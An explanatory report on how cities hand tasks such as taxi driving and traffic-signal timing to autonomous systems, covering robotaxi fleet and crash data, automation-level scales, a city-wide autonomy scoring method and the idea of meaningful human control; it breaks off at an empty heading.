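# Handing city functions to autonomous systems: gradual delegation and human oversight

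## What cities are handing over, and who oversees it

Cities are passing tasks that people used to do, such as driving taxis and timing traffic signals, to systems that act without a person deciding each step. The best-documented case is the robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver. Delegation here means giving a system authority to perform a task, whether or not a person can intervene. Human oversight covers the ways people can watch, correct, restrict or withdraw such a system.

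### One trip across San Francisco

A passenger in San Francisco books a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet. It arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. Halfway through the trip a burst water main has closed the street ahead, and a police officer is waving traffic into a side road. Several people can affect what happens, then or later:

- The passenger chose the destination and can end the ride early, but may not steer or brake.
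- A remote assistant, who may work far from the city, can look at the car's camera images and advise it that the side road is open. The car keeps control of its own driving. This is remote assistance; in remote driving, a person at a distance steers and brakes.
- The police officer can direct the car like any other vehicle, provided that its software recognises the gesture.
- The fleet manager can route the company's other cars around the closure, or take cars out of service.
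- A city official ordered the closure and controls the signals and the kerbs. That official cannot withdraw Waymo's permission to operate, because in California the power sits with the state.
- State regulators can. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry paying passengers in them.
- State legislators can change the law under which both agencies act.

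Oversight happens at three levels. The passenger, the remote assistant and the police officer oversee what a single car does on a particular street, and they act within seconds or minutes. The fleet manager oversees the whole fleet, where one instruction or software update can change how every car behaves. Regulators, legislators and, to a lesser degree, city officials oversee the rules and permits, and they usually take weeks or months to act.

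One layer cannot easily do the work of another. When an assistant gets one car past the water main, the software that made it stop there remains unchanged, and a regulator who suspends a permit cannot immediately clear a stalled car from the road. The layers may also belong to different organisations. Baidu (2026) announced in August that riders in Dubai can book its Apollo Go robotaxis through Uber's app, while a third company, New Horizon Luxury Transport, operates the fleet. A police officer facing a stopped car there may first have to work out which of the three to call.

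### Smart cities, automated systems and autonomous systems

A smart city uses sensors, data networks and software to plan or run its services. The term covers anything from a sensor that shows when a rubbish bin is full to a platform that manages traffic, power and emergency calls across a whole city. Companies also use it to promote their services. Response.jp's *Baidu、完全無人タクシーの商用サービスをアブダビで開始…中東初* (2026) reports that Baidu and its local partner AutoGo presented their driverless service in Abu Dhabi as a step in the emirate's smart city vision. A smart city does not necessarily delegate anything to autonomous systems, because people may still make every decision that the data inform.

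Traffic signals show where delegation begins. A fixed-time signal is automated. It repeats a timetable that an engineer wrote in advance, say 40 seconds of green for the main road and 25 for the side road, whether or not any cars are waiting. With an adaptive signal, the city delegates the timing to software, which divides the green time based on queues measured by detectors and changes the lights without an engineer approving each cycle.

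The adaptive signal is an autonomous system, meaning it senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding each step. Its arithmetic may be quite simple. The engineer still sets limits, such as the minimum crossing time for pedestrians, and can usually switch the junction back to a fixed timetable. A robotaxi is autonomous in the same sense but makes far more kinds of decisions. It is at Level 4 on the car industry's six-level scale of driving automation, which means it does all the driving within set areas and conditions.

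### The scale of robotaxi service at the end of 2026

Waymo is much larger than the other main US operator. By early October 2026 it had more than 4,000 vehicles in 15 US markets and was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Passengers ride with no driver on board. In February the company had reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

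Waymo's robotaxi service is growing in modest steps. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported the opening of Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described a further extension eight weeks later, which covered Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week.

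Waymo's service is much larger in some cities than in others, which a count of cities does not show. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data analysed by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 357,000 a week, or roughly seven in ten of the company's rides nationally. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed Bloomberg's estimates that the fleet at the start of September had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver. Withdrawing the service would therefore affect San Francisco much more than Denver.

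Tesla's service is smaller, and its working cars are harder to count. By early October Texas had authorised 169 of its Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, and 420 Model Y cars for commercial driverless use, though not all of them were necessarily in service. In August, Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) cited a crowdsourced tracker that had shown 28 unsupervised Teslas across six markets a week earlier. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) gives Tesla's own figure of nearly 2 million miles covered without driver supervision by the end of September. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Cybercab rides opened on 19 November in Dallas, the second city to get them.

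Tesla's self-driving cars carry a safety monitor in some states but not in others. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) listed Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as cities with unsupervised rides. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a monitor stays in the car under California's permitting rules because Tesla does not want to give its data to the state's motor vehicle authority, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). If so, the monitor remains because of a reporting requirement in the state's permitting rules.

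A person may be driving a car remotely even when the driver's seat is empty. Engadget noted that this was true of some Tesla rides that looked unsupervised earlier in 2026. The federal crash files are also ambiguous about who is driving. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, whereas its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only the "None" entries for 2021 to 2024 gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company.

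In China, Baidu (2026) reported in October that Apollo Go had a footprint of 30 cities and had driven about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. It did not give total rides or vehicles in those results. Its latest ride total, from a July release about its London tests, was 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter, or about 250,000 a week (Baidu, 2026). The footprint figure does not mean that service is driverless everywhere. The London cars began testing with safety operators on board, and about 240 million of the 350 million kilometres that Apollo Go had recorded worldwide by August were fully driverless.

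Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Its finance chief expected 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). In December, *Pony AI Aktie* (2026) listed only four cities with paid driverless service: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

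### Why public authorities accept the handover

Some governments have made autonomous transport a policy goal. Baidu and Uber cited Dubai's target of making 25% of all trips autonomous by 2030 when they announced their service there in February 2026, in partnership with the city's Roads and Transport Authority. Many US cities have less choice because the state decides.

The main public argument for autonomous vehicles is safety. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people had expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The argument's strength depends on the crash data, and nearly all the usable data concern one company.

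The comparison with human drivers that covers the most miles comes from Waymo, which operates the cars. Its running analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the cars' crash rate with that of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's researchers weight the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They count crashes regardless of fault.

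| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, uses the same method for the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers developed the method, but the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require operators to file, and the company publishes its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

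An independent check, *Rise of the machines*, appeared in July 2026. Its lead author was Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Robotaxi operators must report even minor scrapes, while human crashes mostly enter the data when police file a report. To make the records comparable, the researchers reviewed 736 crashes in which the automation was engaged and judged which ones would normally have reached the police. About 22% qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

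Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement matters more than either figure alone because the IIHS sorted the crashes by its own standard.

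Collision Repair Mag reported crash rates 76% lower than the human average in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average two or three crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer could reverse the result.

### What the critics question

Streetsblog USA objects in a headline that the human driver is far too low a bar. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers or of taxi drivers. Taxi drivers would be the natural comparison for a city replacing taxis.

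Insurance claims give a partial measure of how safe driverless cars are. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Both groups of human drivers still include people who were drunk or distracted.

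The human records are also incomplete. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the IIHS cautioned that roughly half of all crashes and a third of injuries are never reported to the police. These missing crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, which mostly puts Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for this, using a national estimate that may not fit each city, but it doesn't adjust the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

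Empty cars can make driverless crashes look less severe because they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passenger. In a subset of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among occupied robotaxis, the share was 44%. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, although this estimate comes from a small sample in a single-author preprint. Empty cars cannot explain the lower injury rates for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

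Empty miles also affect how much useful travel a city gets from its traffic. Hubbard reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If that share held everywhere, dividing all of Waymo's injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger would give a rate of about 1.3 crashes per million miles, still roughly 64% below the human benchmark.

The most important limit is that one company's safety evidence does not apply to another. *Rise of the machines* restricts its findings to the vehicles it studied, and Waymo was the only operator with enough published mileage to calculate a rate. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has claimed a safety record about ten times that of human drivers, in Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Baidu has also reported one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres, but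 without a matched group of human drivers that figure cannot support Li's claim. Tesla's 2 million unsupervised miles are too few to judge by serious injuries, because human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one such crash over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate. A city that admits several operators because of Waymo's record is partly assuming that the others are safe.

### Access, labour costs and the longer question

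Robotaxis may widen access for some disabled people. A blind passenger can travel alone without depending on a driver's willingness to take a guide dog. A wheelchair user may gain less, because there is no driver to fold the chair or set up a ramp. The vehicle's design also matters. Waymo's new Ojai model has a low step and sliding doors, but passengers have reported trouble with the Cybercab's butterfly doors.

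Robotaxis appeal to companies because they save the driver's wage, but they still need remote assistants, cleaners and depots. The saving depends heavily on how many cars each assistant can handle. So far investors are covering the losses. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, by Infobae's account, and Pony.ai had an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million. Today's fares may therefore be a poor guide to what residents will pay once they rely on the service.

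Each of these reasons has merit, and for Waymo the safety case is strong. But a crash rate measures harm per mile, not whether enough taxi drivers would remain if the service stopped, whether remote staff can keep up with a growing fleet, or whether officials could still suspend the service without stranding people. The same questions arise for signals and for each further task a city delegates. The extreme case is near-total delegation, in which most essential city functions run without people making or checking operating decisions, and people could not readily take back control. No council or legislature would have to vote for that outcome, which raises the question of whether a series of sensible handovers could lead to it.

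## How to measure how much has been delegated

To know whether a city is moving towards near-total delegation, its officials need a way to measure what it has already handed over. There is no agreed unit for this. Engineers have proposed several scales, most of them designed for one machine and its operator. In 2026 a United Nations initiative published a guide to scoring a whole city.

### Ten levels between a person and a computer

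Sheridan and Verplank devised the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), for people who control undersea vehicles remotely. The list below follows the wording most researchers now use, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
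2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

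The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because it changes what happens when nobody responds. At level 5, a new signal timing plan waits until an engineer approves it. At level 6, it takes effect after a delay of perhaps a minute unless she stops it, so it goes ahead if she is away from her desk. From level 7 to level 9, the engineer has no say beforehand, and the levels differ only in what she learns afterwards.

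A single number also doesn't show which part of a task the computer does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided tasks into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In an ambulance control room, for example, software might locate the caller, estimate which crew would arrive first and send that crew the route, while a dispatcher still chooses the crew. Automation is then high for three functions and low for the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The dispatcher now also has to judge when the arrival estimate is wrong.

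Scales like these describe who holds authority, but they are less reliable for predicting how people will use it. An engineer with a veto, for example, may never use it. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that others had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study real operating environments instead of artificial tasks.

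### The driving levels

Cars have their own scale. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, J3016, sorts driving features according to who does three jobs. The first two are controlling the car's steering and speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The third is the fallback, which in J3016 means the response when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain: the roads, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. (For a city, the fallback is broader and includes the people, equipment and procedures that take over when a system stops or someone withdraws it.)

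| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
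| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3 of driving automation, the person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so robotaxi passengers can sleep.

SAE International's levels of driving automation are categories, and it warns against treating them as a ranking or using fractions such as 2.5. Driverless shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed airport tracks for decades, while driving on open roads in bad weather with a Level 3 feature is a much harder task to automate. The presence of Level 4 vehicles in a city therefore reveals little about how much of its transport the city has delegated.

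Officials can't establish a car's level by testing it. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE considers a conclusive test impossible in practice. A Level 3 user who falls asleep still counts as the fallback. A car designed for Level 4 keeps that level during road tests even with a safety operator ready to brake, so the same level could cover both Baidu's London test cars with operators on board and its driverless cars in China.

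Remote assistance does not change the level. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does the driving, so it can be Level 4 whether it needs such help once a month or ten times a day. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because of this kind of dependence, and prefers "cooperative" for systems that rely on outside communication for important functions.

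### When a car stops in a live lane

A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the car may meet this definition by returning to its depot, pulling over or stopping in its current path.

A robotaxi that meets something it cannot handle may stop in a live traffic lane and wait for a remote assistant. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has argued for years that J3016 needs a stricter definition, discussed this case in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* after Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. He would class the car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in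 a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

Under the current wording, a robotaxi company can reasonably argue that its cars are Level 4. A halt in the car's path can count as a minimal risk condition. Also, at Level 3 a person, on board or elsewhere, must be able to take over the driving, whereas a remote assistant only gives advice. On this reading, the car provided its own fallback by stopping, and the assistant is helping it start again.

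Smith objects that this reading makes the definition circular. If a minimal risk condition is any stop the system can make, every system that can stop will always reach one. A car that could only stop in its lane would then be Level 4, although that behaviour has long been the standard example of Level 3.

In an earlier post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), he proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the safest state the car can reach, given its faults. The expected condition is the state a properly working driving system would reach with that vehicle on that road.

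He gave three examples. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane satisfies both definitions. The same is true when a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but the driving system has still failed, because the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder.

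Under Smith's proposed minimum standard, the car should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system, prevents it. A poor design would not lower that standard, so a car without enough backup power would fail it, whereas the current wording might excuse the car. Smith admits that the boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

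Under this rule, a working robotaxi has failed if it waits for advice in a traffic lane beside a free kerb. If parked cars fill the kerb, whether it has failed is less clear, because a human driver might have had to stop in the lane too.

The dispute matters to cities because a "Level 4" car is supposed to handle trouble when no person is available. If stopping in the lane counts as handling it, a fleet could block streets whenever requests for help outnumber assistants and still be working as its maker intended. A permit that only required Level 4 would not rule this out. A permit that required cars to leave the traffic lane wherever possible would at least make the blockage a violation.

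SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clarifying the line between Levels 3 and 4 as one of the main aims of the 2021 revision. The revision did not settle the matter, and Smith has since reported that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition", which he regards as a step backwards.

### A score for a whole city

J3016 classifies one driving feature at a time. Geray, in *Autonomous cities and AI*, sets out a method for scoring every system in a city and combining the results. The guide appeared in 2026 under United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a United Nations initiative. Okan Geray, who chairs U4SSC, works for Digital Dubai, and the guide presents his own views, not official UN policy. He uses four levels:

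- Human in the loop: the system only advises. A person reviews its output, makes the final decision and starts the action.
- Human on the loop: the system acts within tight limits while an operator monitors it continuously and can step in.
- Human in command: people set the objectives and limits but take no part in individual actions.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts with no human intervention or monitoring, and nobody can override it while it operates.

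Assessors score each capability of a system from 1 to 4, or 0 if the capability is absent. They apply this scale to nine questions: four on how the system senses and interprets its surroundings, three on how it makes decisions and two on how it learns. They also rate the system on 20 general factors, including privacy, safety, reliability and human intervention.

The nine questions leave out acting, one of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues identified. The definitions of the levels partly make up for this by describing who may carry out an action. But an assessor has no separate place to record, for example, that a system may dim the street lights but not switch them off.

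Robotaxis also fit the levels awkwardly. "In command" comes closest, though remote assistants take part in some individual decisions. The fleet is not quite "on the loop", because an assistant responds to requests rather than monitoring each car continuously. It isn't "out of the loop", because the company can withdraw its cars. Geray allows cities to add finer levels, which would fit robotaxis better but make cities harder to compare.

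A city can then average its systems' scores, or give more weight to systems whose failure would do the most harm, such as energy and water. Geray cautions that a high score is not automatically desirable, and that a good average can hide weak governance in a critical system. He wants cities to publish risk profiles and written findings alongside any overall score.

The guide has a four-step method:

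1. Measure the current autonomy of each system, and record its risks and dependencies.
2. Set a target for each system, which need not be the highest level.
3. Carry out a plan to reach the targets, starting with pilots.
4. Evaluate the results, then repeat the cycle.

The title of Geray's third step refers to enhancing the extent of autonomy, and he expects cities to widen the scope as they gain experience. A city could lower a target, but he describes no procedure for returning a task to people. His general factors include how often people intervene and whether staff have the necessary skills, but not how long it would take people to resume running a service.

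Geray also writes that decision-making authority "cannot be fully delegated to automated systems". In context, he means that governments shouldn't fully delegate it, because human judgment and accountability remain indispensable. He doesn't identify anything that would physically prevent them from doing so. The scoring method also allows for full delegation, since a city that took humans out of the loop in every system would score 4 throughout.

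### Two cities with the same average

An invented example, using a simpler scale than Geray's, shows what we can miss by looking only at a total. A score of 0 means people do the task, 1 means a system advises them, 2 means the system acts but a person can step in, and 3 means it acts and nobody can step in.

| City function | City A | City B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
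| Energy | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Permits | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Street lighting | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Simple average | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Weighted score | 1.0 | 1.4 | |

The simple averages are identical, although people in City A make every decision and people in City B have lost control of the power supply. Weighting helps because it raises City B's score to (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 1.4.

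But the ranking now depends on who chooses the weights. If officials gave signals a weight of 0.4 and energy 0.2, City B would score 0.8 and appear to have delegated less than City A. The arithmetic also treats a move from 0 to 1, where people gain an adviser, as equal to a move from 2 to 3, where they lose the ability to step in.

Neither score reflects the signals' dependence on the energy system. City B's signals score 0 because engineers still set every one themselves, but software that nobody can override allocates the electricity they run on. If the software cuts off a district, the signals there go dark unless they have backup power, and the engineers cannot restore them remotely.

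Geray uses the dependence of signals on energy as an example of how city systems affect one another. His first step includes mapping such links, but he does not count them in the total. One of his nine questions covers whether a system takes in data from connected systems, but not whether it would stop working without them. A city would need a separate list of what each function requires to keep running.

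### Four separate measures

Cities would learn more by recording four things separately for each function: scope, authority to act, chance to intervene and reversibility.

Scope is how much the system does. It includes the tasks, districts and hours it covers and its share of all cases, such as the proportion of a city's taxi trips made in robotaxis. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, distinguish scope from level using two robot vacuum cleaners. One crosses a room and avoids obstacles. The other also schedules its cleaning around its owner's day, so it has greater scope. Fisher and colleagues note that a system's level can fall as its scope widens, because the wider scope may include tasks that the system cannot do alone.

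Authority to act is what the system may do without prior approval. The ten levels measure this well if a city applies them to each kind of action separately. Signal software might change green times at level 7, acting first and informing an engineer afterwards, but close a lane at level 5, acting only after an engineer approves.

A city can measure whether staff could actually stop an action in time by comparing the number of cases with the number they can check, and the time they have with the time they need. *Adaptive Cities* (Gershenson, Santi and Ratti, 2016) describes semi-autonomous traffic lights as ones that people supervise and can override. That override is useful only if someone notices the problem, understands it and has time to respond. Suppose that software proposes 120 signal changes an hour, each of which takes effect after one minute unless an engineer vetoes it. If she needs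 a minute to check each change, her oversight capacity, the number of cases she can properly examine in a given time, is 60 an hour. The other 60 changes go through unexamined, so she has no real veto over half the decisions, even though the system is at level 6 on paper.

Reversibility is the ability to return the task to people within an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. To measure it, a city needs to know how many trained staff and how much working equipment remain, and how many hours or months a return would take. It can establish the return time only by practising. According to Smith, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended in late 2024 that planners study how a loss of skills or labour could affect evacuations and other emergencies. The department has since disbanded the committee.

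These measures can change while the official level stays the same. Suppose a robotaxi company doubles its fleet in a city, with the same software and the same number of remote assistants. The fleet stays at Level 4 under J3016, while the scope of delegation roughly doubles. The cars' authority is unchanged, but each assistant has twice as many cars to help, so the chance to intervene falls. If taxi drivers leave the trade because of the new competition, reversibility falls too.

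## What makes human control meaningful

A person who has time to stop a system may still not control it, because they may not know what it was about to do or whether stopping it will help. Governments and campaigners encountered this problem while debating autonomous weapons, and began to call for "meaningful human control". They argued that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use force and remain morally responsible for them. The idea won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required of designers or regulators.

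In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. They were thinking mainly of weapons but meant the conditions to cover self-driving cars as well. Much later research builds on their account.

### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from a theory of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that to be responsible, a person must decide in a way that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but be too afraid to leave. It would be unfair to blame her, because her behaviour does not respond to the reasons she recognises. Santoni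 de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of how its users and makers act, and apply both requirements to the people and the machine together.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It must register the relevant facts, and its behaviour must change when people's reasons change. For example, officials might close a street to keep vehicles out of flooding from a burst water main. A robotaxi tracks that reason if it avoids the street during the closure and would use the street again once officials reopened it.

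Whether humans meaningfully control a system depends on what it would do in different circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a robotaxi that gave way to fire engines only because they were red would fail to give way to a yellow one, however good its record with red ones.

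Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands it and is answerable for it. That person must be in a position to know what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects.

To meet this condition, at least one person must both know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the whole condition, even though everyone means well.

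These conditions explain why a stop button may give little control. Suppose an attendant in a traffic control room has only one instruction, which is to press the button when a red lamp lights up. If she sees an ambulance that needs a green light, she cannot give it one with the button, so the signals do not respond to her reasons. She also doesn't know why the lamp comes on or what the junctions will do after she presses the button. If nobody else fills these gaps, the system fails both tracking and tracing, even though she can stop it in a second.

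An engineer who wrote the signal software years ago in another country may contribute more. Suppose he set a minimum crossing time so that slow walkers could reach the kerb. The lights now respond to that reason at every junction, on every cycle, and he understands how they work. But he only partly satisfies tracking, because the lights cannot respond to needs he did not foresee. He also only partly satisfies tracing if he believes that the city, rather than he, is responsible for any injuries.

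Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. Likewise, a taxi company that deliberately programmed its cars to speed would be in control of them.

### Four people and one robotaxi

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers could use. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The table applies this property, along with tracking and tracing, to four people connected with a robotaxi trip.

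| Person | What they know | What they can change | How quickly | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | What they see from the seat, and little about how the car decides | The destination, or whether the ride continues | Seconds to ask, longer for the car to stop safely | Their own conduct, such as opening a door into a cyclist's path |
| Remote assistant | The camera images and the car's request for help | The advice that one car receives | Seconds or minutes | Careless advice, if the training, images and time were adequate |
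| Fleet manager | The fleet's performance, its known faults and its staffing | Routes, service area and the number of cars in use | Minutes for a route, longer for new software | Keeping cars in service despite a known fault or too few staff |
| Licensing official | What the company must report, and what investigators find | The terms of the permit, or whether the company keeps it | Usually weeks or months | Weak permit terms, or ignoring evidence of danger |

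The passenger is nearest to the car but has the least control over its driving. The fleet manager may never see the street, but comes closest to meeting the tracing condition because they can understand the cars' weaknesses and have the authority to act on them. Whether a particular manager meets the condition depends on the company. A manager who controls the routes but never hears about software faults does not meet it, because they lack the necessary knowledge.

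The remote assistant's position is the hardest to judge. Van den Hoven has argued that pilots, who face a similar problem, should check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check may be to blame if he later cannot act. But engineers and inspectors must make such checks possible, and if they don't, the responsibility moves to them. By the same reasoning, an assistant should report a poor video link. If the company ignores her report, it becomes more responsible than she is for the advice she gives using that link.

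The official can help satisfy tracking without intervening in a trip. If a permit requires cars to stop outside traffic lanes wherever possible, and the company builds that rule into its software, the official's reason for wanting clear streets affects every car. The official still needs enough information to tell whether the rule works.

### Direct and indirect control

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect control, which is close to the difference between an assistant's advice and an official's permit terms. Direct control is a person's ability to operate or override a system while it runs. Indirect control, or control by design, consists mainly of what people do to make a system reliable and predictable, including testing, legal requirements, data recorders and permits. It also includes any ethical rules people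 give the system for an unavoidable crash, an area regulators had hardly addressed at the time.

Firlej and Taeihagh compared American policy on autonomous weapons and vehicles from 2012 to 2018. The Department of Defense required weapon designs that allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment". But in cases of urgent military need, officials could waive most testing and even the requirement that an operator be able to override the weapon. The legal review was the only requirement they could not waive. The Department of Transportation, by contrast, stopped assuming that a vehicle would have a human driver.

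State rules in the same period varied widely. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. California allowed the seat to be empty if a remote operator could monitor the car, while Florida dropped the requirement for a human driver in the vehicle. Firlej and Taeihagh found no requirement that an automated driving system pass anything like the vision test for human drivers.

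They counted California's remote operators as a form of direct control, because an operator could override the car. A remote assistant who only gives advice has less control. When a permit mentions a "remote operator", the city should therefore ask whether that person can make the car stop or move, or can only advise.

Indirect control reaches every car at once and doesn't depend on someone reacting in time. But it requires designers and regulators to anticipate what will happen, and Firlej and Taeihagh note that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. They conclude that both kinds of control still matter, though people's direct role is shifting from operating the systems to overriding them.

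### A proposal for shared streets

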